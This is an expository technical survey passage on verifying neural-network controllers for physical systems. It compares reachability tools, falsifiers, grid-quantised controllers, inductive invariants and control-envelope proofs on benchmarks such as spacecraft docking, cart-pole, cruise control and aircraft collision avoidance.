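The navigation task is the closest in the suite to a controlled experiment because its two networks differ only in their training. Both have the same size and control the same robot from the same initial set over 30 control steps. The developers trained the "standard" network on single states and the "robust" one on whole sets of states.

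| Tool | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 boxes | 22.5 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 32.6 s, 225 boxes |

With dimension and horizon fixed, training changed CORA's time by a factor of about 180. It also decided whether JuliaReach found a proof at all. CROWN-Reach's developers had to cut the robot's two starting coordinates into 40 and 16 parts for the standard network but only into five each for the robust one. (immrax again analysed a version in which the network updates its output continuously.)

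The likely reason is that training on sets rewards a network for giving similar outputs across a whole region of states. Bounds on such a network are tighter, so the computed set grows less per step. In terms of the simple loop, training lowers the growth factor, which splitting cannot do.

However, this evidence comes from one pair of networks. Verification times can also vary between training runs of the same method, and Sasaki and colleagues don't report by how much. Nor do they compare how well the two controllers perform the task, beyond whether they meet the requirement.

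### Simulating the network instead of bounding it

Most reachability tools calculate bounds for every neuron, so a larger network requires more computation and usually produces more error. Two methods avoid this by treating the network as a black box and only running it on chosen inputs.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, present a tool called DeepNNC that bounds the result of a whole run at once. It relies on a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the state at a given time can change per unit of change in the starting state. Suppose that the tool has simulated runs from two starting points a and b and obtained the final values φ(a) and φ(b). For every start in between, the final value is at least

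(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2.

DeepNNC computes this bound for every interval between simulated points, adds a new simulation in the interval with the lowest bound, and repeats. It stops when the lowest simulated value is close enough to the lowest bound. A similar search gives the maximum.

In the simple loop, the state after three steps is one eighth of its starting value, so K is 1/8. Simulations from −1 and 1 end at −0.125 and 0.125. From these two simulations, the formula gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.125 = −0.125, which is the exact minimum. No error accumulates, because the tool never passes a set from one step to the next.

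Finding K is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid constant exists by combining separate constants for the plant and the network over all control steps. For the simple loop, such a calculation would add 1 for the state's direct effect on the next state and 0.5 for its effect through the network. The resulting constant grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, as the intervals did, because the calculation also ignores that the two effects partly cancel.

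DeepNNC therefore estimates K by taking the steepest slope between simulated points and multiplying it by a safety factor. If the slope is steeper somewhere between two points, the estimate can be too low and the computed set can miss reachable states. Zhang and colleagues call their method sound, but it is sound only if the estimate is high enough, so a "safe" verdict from DeepNNC is a weaker guarantee than one from CORA or JuliaReach.

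Higher dimension still requires much more computation. When there are several uncertain starting values, DeepNNC nests its searches, so every point it tries for the first value requires a complete search over all the others. With ten points per search, two values take 100 simulations and six take a million. DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds on five of its six benchmarks and about 3.7 seconds on the sixth, which appears to be the four-variable TORA system. In a case study of the airplane, which has six uncertain starting values, Zhang and colleagues showed a violation using only the top tenth of each range, or a millionth of the initial set's volume.

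The choice of activation function made almost no difference to DeepNNC's running time. On the sixth benchmark, DeepNNC took between 3.6 and 3.7 seconds for each of four networks with different activation functions, while the older tool ReachNN* took between 1,130 and 13,350 seconds. Network size should also matter little, because a larger network only makes each simulation somewhat slower, but the paper's main experiments don't vary the size.

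### A controller that rounds its inputs

Tian and colleagues do vary the size. Their tool, BBReach, requires a network with an extra layer that maps the state to a cell of a fixed grid before passing it to the rest of the network. With cells of width 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) maps to the cell that spans 0.3 to 0.4 in the first dimension and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. All states in a cell receive the same control input, so running the network once per cell gives its output for every state in that cell.

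In each control step, BBReach cuts the current set along the grid lines and runs the network once for each piece to get a constant control input. It then encloses the plant's motion under that input and merges neighbouring boxes that line up closely enough. Only the plant calculation and the merging add error.

The simple loop shows why this helps. Suppose the cells have width 0.5 and the controller returns the negative of the cell's midpoint. The piece [0.5, 1] receives the input −0.75 and moves to [0.125, 0.625]. The piece [0, 0.5] receives −0.25 and moves to [−0.125, 0.375]. The other two pieces mirror these. The whole set is within [−0.625, 0.625] after one step and within [−0.375, 0.375] after two. Each piece keeps its width instead of growing by half, so the proof holds for any horizon.

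Tian and colleagues trained networks of different sizes for seven tasks and compared BBReach with POLAR and Verisig 2.0, which analysed ordinary networks of the same size. The table gives single-core times in seconds for two of the tasks.

| Task and network | BBReach | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, tanh, 3 × 20 neurons | 15.4 | 84 | 113 |
| Cruise control, tanh, 4 × 100 | 15.2 | 677 | 2,617 |
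| Cruise control, ReLU, 3 × 20 | 15.2 | 26 | not supported |
| Cruise control, ReLU, 4 × 100 | 18.4 | 58 | not supported |
| Task B5, tanh, 3 × 100 | 13.3 | 38 | 157 |
| Task B5, tanh, 4 × 200 | 8.2 | 157 | 1,443 |

When the tanh networks for cruise control grew from 60 to 400 hidden neurons, POLAR took eight times as long and Verisig 2.0 took 23 times as long, while BBReach's time stayed the same. BBReach verified all 28 instances. POLAR verified 24, and its four failures were all on the larger networks for their tasks, but it was faster than BBReach on several small networks.

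Because the tools analysed different controllers, part of the advantage may come from how the controllers behave. The method also can't be used on existing controllers, such as those in ARCH-COMP, unless they are retrained with the extra layer. Tian and colleagues found that training with the extra layer took at most a few seconds longer and that the resulting controllers earned similar rewards.

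BBReach avoids the extra computation that larger networks require, but not the extra computation that higher dimensions require. A box that spans five cells in every direction covers 25 cells in two dimensions and 15,625 in six. Merging kept the number of boxes small and stable in the experiments, but Tian and colleagues warn that the number could still explode in the worst case. In practice, grid fineness affected running time more than dimension did. BBReach needed over 40 seconds for one two-variable task and about 4 seconds for another, more than 110 seconds for the four-variable TORA system, and 15 to 18 seconds for six-variable cruise control.

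### What counts as a dimension in a search

A falsifier's search space has one dimension for each uncertain starting value and one for each control point of an input signal. State variables with a known starting value add no dimensions, since the simulator calculates them.

In the benchmarks described by Khandait and colleagues, the F-16 model has 16 continuous variables but only three search dimensions. The chain of five cars has 40 search dimensions, because each of its two inputs has 20 segments in the fixed format.

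The horizon also affects falsification differently from reachability analysis. A simulation of 500 control steps takes about ten times as long as one of 50, but apart from small numerical errors, nothing accumulates that could make the result useless. A longer horizon enlarges the search space only if the input signal needs more segments. The cart-pole has no input signal, so a falsifier would search over four starting values whether the run lasted 50 steps or 500.

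The effect of search dimension on the chance of finding a violation depends on where the violations lie. If a violation requires all d numbers that define a signal to be in the top tenth of their ranges, only one random signal in 10ᵈ is a counterexample. If only one particular number has to be there, one signal in ten is a counterexample, however large d is. If any one of the numbers is enough, the proportion of counterexamples rises with d and reaches 77% with 14 numbers.

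The levitating magnet's basic requirement resembles this last case, since every extra jump in the reference gave random sampling another chance of a violation.

Across different models, the number of search dimensions poorly predicts how hard falsification is. Kundu and colleagues report that most tools in the 2024 competition failed to falsify the F-16 model, which has only three search dimensions. But one requirement on the five cars, that the gap between the last two never exceed 40, is easy to falsify even in 40 dimensions. In 2026 the reinforcement learning tool CRLFal found a violation in all ten runs, after 5.1 simulations on average.

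Kundu and colleagues' own experiments suggest instead that the difficulty depends on how rare violations are. For three requirements on the same navigation model (which has no neural controller), 2.77%, 0.07% and 0.003% of random runs violated the requirement, and FlexiFal's decision tree method needed 3.8, 16.6 and 148 seconds, respectively. Since the model was the same, the increase in time came from the requirements.

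The rarity of violations under random sampling doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. No random run violated the requirement for a linear cruise control model with ten variables or a synthetic model with two. FlexiFal falsified the cruise control model in 1.5 seconds but ran out of time after an hour on the synthetic one. A guided search can succeed quickly if it can use earlier runs to choose where to look next, and dimension doesn't determine whether it can.

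Some results fit the expectation that more dimensions make a search harder. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, the single pendulum has two uncertain starting values, while the double pendulum, the unicycle and TORA have four. S-TaLiRo needed at least five times as many simulations on average for those three systems as for the single pendulum. A run had to hit a small box in those tests, which resembles the case where every number matters. But the boxes also differed in size and position, so these averages don't isolate the effect of dimension.

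A falsification search can start with few dimensions and add more only when needed. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a method that starts with constant input signals and gradually adds control points. Each new point adds two dimensions to the search, its time and its value. This allows more signals, and so more chances of a violation, but it also raises the minimum number of simulations required.

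## What does it mean when no proof and no counterexample is found?

When the tools find neither a proof nor a counterexample, the controller may be safe or unsafe. A reachability tool usually fails to settle the question because its computed set has grown too large, and a falsifier usually fails because it has used all its simulations.

On five of the 23 neural instances in 2026, at least one reachability tool tried and failed to reach a verdict. According to Sasaki and colleagues, other tools proved three of these: the quadrotor, the "less robust" double pendulum, and the navigation task with the standard network. Those three failures were therefore due to the tools' limits, not a fault in the controller. Three cases are a small sample, though, and simulation had already found the easy violations elsewhere in the suite. The other two instances, spacecraft docking and cart-pole, remain undecided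 on their full initial sets.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a network steers a spacecraft near its target for 40 seconds, and the speed must stay below a limit that rises with distance. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds, and JuliaReach also failed to find a proof. CROWN-Reach and immrax reported no result. The developers of both CORA and JuliaReach say their simulated runs looked fine.

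CORA's computed set grew far beyond the positions that a spacecraft obeying the speed limit could reach. Its developers plot one position coordinate on an axis from −50 to 200 metres. Within the speed limit, a spacecraft can travel at most about 21 metres in 40 seconds, so its coordinate would stay between about 49 and 127 metres.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which they describe as the only nonlinear one in the competition. They call the plant and controller comparatively simple. Speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved, whereas the boundary in cruise control is flat. A simple check would compare the highest speed in the computed set with the limit at the shortest distance, even if no single run combines the two.

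However, the requirement can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't affect how fast CORA's set grows, and JuliaReach proved the same requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities. That change leaves much more room below the speed limit. At the worst start in the full set, the speed is within 2% of the limit, so a bound that is about 5 millimetres per second too high in each direction would fail the check. According to the plant equations, a spacecraft coasting towards the target from that start would break the limit after about 11 seconds, so a proof has to show that the network slows it down in time.

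In the smaller set, the spacecraft starts at no more than 0.198 metres per second, and the speed limit is never below 0.2. Even a spacecraft that never fired its thrusters would meet the requirement from every start. JuliaReach's proof therefore shows that the network doesn't accelerate the spacecraft past the limit, but it doesn't show that the network slows it down when necessary.

### What a proof on a smaller initial set covers

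When a tool can't prove the full instance, its developers sometimes report a proof for a smaller initial set. The table gives the three cases from 2026. The volume is the product of the fractions kept in each dimension, so for cart-pole it is 0.4⁴.

| Instance | Tool | Part of the starting ranges kept | Share of the volume | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | JuliaReach | Half of each velocity range, all positions | 25% | Open |
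| Cart-pole | CORA | 40% of each of four ranges | 2.6% | Open |
| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | 1% of each of six ranges | One part in 10¹² | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |

The volume shrinks quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving each range would leave 6% of the volume for cart-pole and less than 2% for the quadrotor. The fraction of each range is therefore the better measure of how close a tool came to the full proof.

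JuliaReach was far from proving the quadrotor benchmark by either measure. Covering the full set would require 10¹² boxes of the size it proved. Checking them one after another, at about 10 seconds each, would take more than 300,000 years. CORA proved the full set in 33 seconds, so JuliaReach's proved set was tiny because the tool lacked precision on this problem, not because the quadrotor is unsafe.

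Measuring coverage by volume also treats every start equally, although some are much riskier than others. In docking, every start from which the spacecraft has to brake lies in the unproven 75%. For cart-pole, CORA's proof covers pole angles of up to 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees), but the benchmark allows up to 0.1, and the larger angles need the strongest corrections.

### A maze that reachability tools could not always settle

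*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) describes a small system in which a different kind of proof settled several unknown results. A network moves an object through a two-dimensional maze. It reads the object's position (x, y) and returns two numbers, a and b, which set the next position to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7, and must stay in a safe rectangle with x between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98.

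Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks with two hidden layers each, from 32 to 1,024 neurons per layer, and ran NNV and JuliaReach over 50 steps. Every analysis finished within seconds, but each tool failed to prove safety for two networks. The computed sets extended outside the safe rectangle, and the paper attributes this to over-approximation. It doesn't mention splitting the initial set, which might have produced the missing proofs.

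Their own method looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. If the method finds such a set, the system is safe for unlimited time.

Checking an invariant takes far fewer pieces on the one-dimensional loop from earlier, where interval arithmetic needed about 320 million to prove 50 steps. The candidate invariant [−1, 1] can be cut into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the control input lies in [−1, 0], so the next state lies in [0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−0.5, 1]. By symmetry, the next state from [−1, 0] lies in [−1, 0.5]. Both intervals are inside [−1, 1], so two pieces give a proof for any number of steps. The errors don't build up because the method checks only one step and never continues from an enlarged set.

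For the maze, the candidate is the rectangle with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. The algorithm bounds the network's outputs over the rectangle and uses a solver to check whether every permitted next position is inside it. If so, the proof is complete. If every next position is outside, the candidate fails. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the rectangle in half along both dimensions and repeats the test on the four pieces.

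The table shows the networks on which the methods disagreed. For the other five, all three succeeded.

| Neurons | NNV, 50 steps | JuliaReach, 50 steps | Invariant method, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 40 | No proof | Safe | Safe, 0.7 s |
| 2 × 128 | Safe | Safe | Candidate refuted, 2.2 s |
| 2 × 512 | No proof | No proof | Safe, 3.0 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | Safe | No proof | Safe, 1.9 s |

Whenever a reachability tool failed to find a proof, the controller turned out to be safe. But the invariant method failed on the 2 × 128 network, for which both reachability tools had found a proof. According to an appendix to the paper, the invariant method verified every case, but this conflicts with the paper's results for this network. Some states in the candidate rectangle lead out of it, but the object may never reach those states from its starting positions. Refuting the candidate therefore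 doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, and a different rectangle might have worked. A person has to propose the candidate, and Zhou and Tripakis leave automating that step to future work.

### The steam condenser

The steam condenser is the open case among the neural benchmarks for falsifiers. Its pressure must stay within a narrow band from second 30 on. Khandait and colleagues (2026) report only zero falsification rates for it, in both input formats, even though ATheNA's developers had written a score that rewards large swings in the steam flow from second 29.5 on. FalCAuN's developers restricted the input to three values, 3.99, 4.00 and 4.01, with one second between control points, which still leaves more than 10¹⁶ possible signals.

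The condenser model comes from a 2019 paper by Yaghoubi and Fainekos on gray-box testing, in which a search uses some knowledge of the system's internals. Khandait and colleagues don't mention whether that method ever found a violation of the requirement. The 2026 tools' failure to find one is therefore no evidence that nobody has found one, let alone that none exists.

How much a failed search shows depends on how the tool chose its inputs. If N independent random signals all meet the requirement, then with 95% confidence, less than about 3/N of the input space violates it. A tool can try at most 15,000 signals in ten runs, which gives a bound of 0.02% but doesn't rule out a violation. The 3/N bound doesn't apply to an optimiser, which concentrates its simulations where it predicts low robustness and may miss the region with the violations.

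A controller can be unsafe even if it never fails in simulation. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. It didn't crash in 30,000 simulated steps. A formal analysis then showed that the network could choose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The danger appeared only for particular sequences of turbulence, which almost never occurred when the simulator drew the wind at random.

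### Part-X's bounds on the violating share

A search that finds no counterexample may still have missed violations. Part-X estimates what share of the whole input space violates the requirement. It fits a separate statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to each region of the space. If the model for a region is clear enough, Part-X classifies the region as satisfying or violating the requirement. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and simulates more inputs there. The final estimate has a lower and an upper bound at 95% confidence.

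| Requirement and input format | Runs with a violation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet (NN), free | 10 of 10 | 48.4% | 88.0% |
| Magnet (NN), fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 | 13.6% |
| Condenser (SC), free | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Condenser (SC), fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.0027% |

The condenser's upper bound in the fixed format means at most about one signal in 37,000 would violate the requirement. Random sampling would need about 111,000 simulations without a violation to support the same bound, but Part-X uses at most 2,000 per run, so the additional confidence has to come from the Gaussian processes.

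According to Khandait and colleagues, Part-X assumes only that the robustness is locally continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump when an input changes slightly, except at isolated boundaries. But a continuous function can have a dip between two sampled points that is too narrow for the model to predict. The confidence level is correct only if the fitted models describe the robustness well, including in regions with few samples. The fixed format has 20 input values, and halving the range of each makes about a million boxes. With 2,000 simulations, Part-X can visit at most 0.2% of them.

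Some of Part-X's results cast doubt on its bounds. One requirement on the automatic transmission is that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the fixed format, Part-X reports an upper bound of zero, although it found a violation in all ten of its runs. Random sampling also found a violation in every run, after 74 simulations on average, so more than 1% of the signals probably violate the requirement. Part-X also reports an upper bound of zero for a requirement on the chain of five cars, although it found violations in nine of ten runs with free inputs and in all ten with fixed inputs. Neither system has a neural controller, but these results show that an upper bound of zero, such as the condenser's with free inputs, can be wrong.

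The magnet's high lower bound is also doubtful. If 48% of the inputs violated the requirement, random sampling would find a violation after about two simulations, but Part-X needed 15 on average. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse the bounds in depth.

Even a correct upper bound of zero would show only that violating inputs fill no volume. It would not prove that there are none, because a single input or a thin surface of inputs has no volume. The bound also applies only to signals that the tool can generate. With free inputs, these are smooth curves, so the bound doesn't cover the signals with jumps that the competition would permit.

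### Searching for the edge of the safe region

A developer can look for the largest initial set that a tool can prove safe, instead of asking for one verdict on a large set. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) did this with NNV for emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a network trained by reinforcement learning controls the brake. A second network converts the braking force and the speed into an acceleration, which updates a linear model of the car every 1/15 of a second.

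The requirement is that the time to collision must exceed the time needed to stop under full braking, which is about v/12.5 seconds at a speed of v metres per second. As long as this holds, full braking can still prevent a crash. A full stop takes about v²/25 metres, so a car 10 metres away can stop in time only if it is travelling below 15.8 metres per second.

For each 10-metre range of starting distances, the search begins with a top speed that NNV can prove safe. It raises that speed in small steps, rerunning the analysis each time, until the verdict becomes "uncertain". The table compares some of the results with the speed above which even full braking would fail from the shortest distance in the range.

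| Starting distance (m) | Highest speed proved safe (m/s) | Limit for full braking (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 4 | 15.8 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 27.4 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 35.4 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 41.8 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 47.4 |

The undecided speeds lie between the last two columns. Above the full-braking limit, no controller could avoid a crash. Part of the undecided range may be unsafe for this network, which may have learned little about fast starts at short range because its training runs began about 100 metres away at 25 to 28 metres per second. The search by Tran and colleagues stops at the first "uncertain" result, so it guarantees safety for only part of the safe region, although they say they found all of it. They report no search for violations at higher speeds.

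The proofs also cover only 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds. In one simulated run, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.6 metres per second and took 8.5 seconds to stop. A proof for such a start guarantees that full braking would still work after 3.3 seconds, but not that the network would then brake hard enough.

The same paper narrows the undecided range for cruise control from both sides, using four networks with 3 to 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons each. It uses the ARCH-COMP scenario and divides the lead car's starting position into 2-metre ranges. NNV proved the five-layer network safe for every range from 90 to 110 metres, but proved the ten-layer network safe only from 100 metres upwards. Random simulation found violations for all four networks when the lead car started at 65 to 70 metres, and none when it started further ahead. The undecided range is therefore 70 to 90 metres for the five-layer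 network and 70 to 100 metres for the ten-layer network.

Most of that range is probably safe. A following car that held its speed would keep the required distance for 5 seconds if the lead car started at 75 metres or more. The ten-layer network could fail there only by accelerating towards the lead car, and the simulations showed no sign of that. Its undecided range is probably wider because the extra layers increase the over-approximation.

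### Proofs for unlimited time

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, can prove a neural-network controller safe without following the system through time. It uses a control envelope, a rule for which actions a controller may take in each state. Someone must first prove, in differential dynamic logic (a logic for physical systems), that any controller that follows the rule stays safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE then reduces the safety question to whether the network, considered alone, chooses a permitted action in every state that the proof covers. If it does, the unlimited-time guarantee applies to the network.

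In Teuber and colleagues' version of cruise control, the lead car drives at constant speed and the network picks the following car's acceleration at least every 0.1 time units. Full braking is a deceleration of 100 in the model's units. Suppose the cars are 5 apart and closing at a speed of 25. Full braking would stop the approach within a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state is still safe. If the following car kept its speed for 0.1 time units, the gap would shrink to 2.5, which is too short for full braking to prevent a crash. The envelope therefore forbids keeping the speed here but permits full braking. One of the networks they trained made a wrong choice near these values, and a simulated run ended in a crash.

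Such questions contain squares and products, but verifiers for standalone networks usually accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, therefore encloses each curve between straight pieces, divides the input space into tiles and runs an existing verifier on each tile. The approximation can produce false alarms, so Mosaic rechecks every suspected violation. The network is exactly linear in the region around a suspected violation where each ReLU neuron stays on or stays off, which lets a solver test the original nonlinear condition there without approximation.

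Given enough time, Mosaic either proves that a ReLU network always follows the envelope or lists every region where it doesn't. A time limit on the solver can leave some regions unresolved, as in the Zeppelin study. In a listed region, the network chooses a forbidden action, so the guarantee is lost. But the system may never reach such a state from a particular initial set, as with the refuted rectangle in the maze.

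For the larger of Teuber and colleagues' two cruise control networks, the list covered about 3% of the inputs. They trained this network further, starting more of the runs in the listed regions. They then proved in 124 seconds that the new version was safe everywhere except at distances below about 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. They also tried NNV, JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR on 0.009% of the states, with several settings each. Only NNV found a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered 0.1 time units. The failures are weak evidence, because the tools' developers did not choose the settings.

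A larger test concerned aircraft collision avoidance, with the other aircraft in level flight. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLU neurons, compared with 100 in the ARCH-COMP version. Teuber and colleagues left out the "clear of conflict" advisory and analysed the other eight networks:

- The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for unlimited time. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The first one succeeded only because of the exact check, since the approximation alone had produced false alarms.
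- The other six are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. The full lists took about four to five and a half hours, but the first region appeared after at most 84 minutes.

In one counterexample, the pilot is following advice to climb when the network switches to advising a descent. Six seconds later, the two aircraft nearly collide.

The main obstacle to wider use is that someone has to find an envelope and prove it safe for each new type of system. The current software also supports only ReLU networks, so it could not settle the docking benchmark, whose network has tanh neurons, or the steam condenser benchmark, whose network is recurrent.
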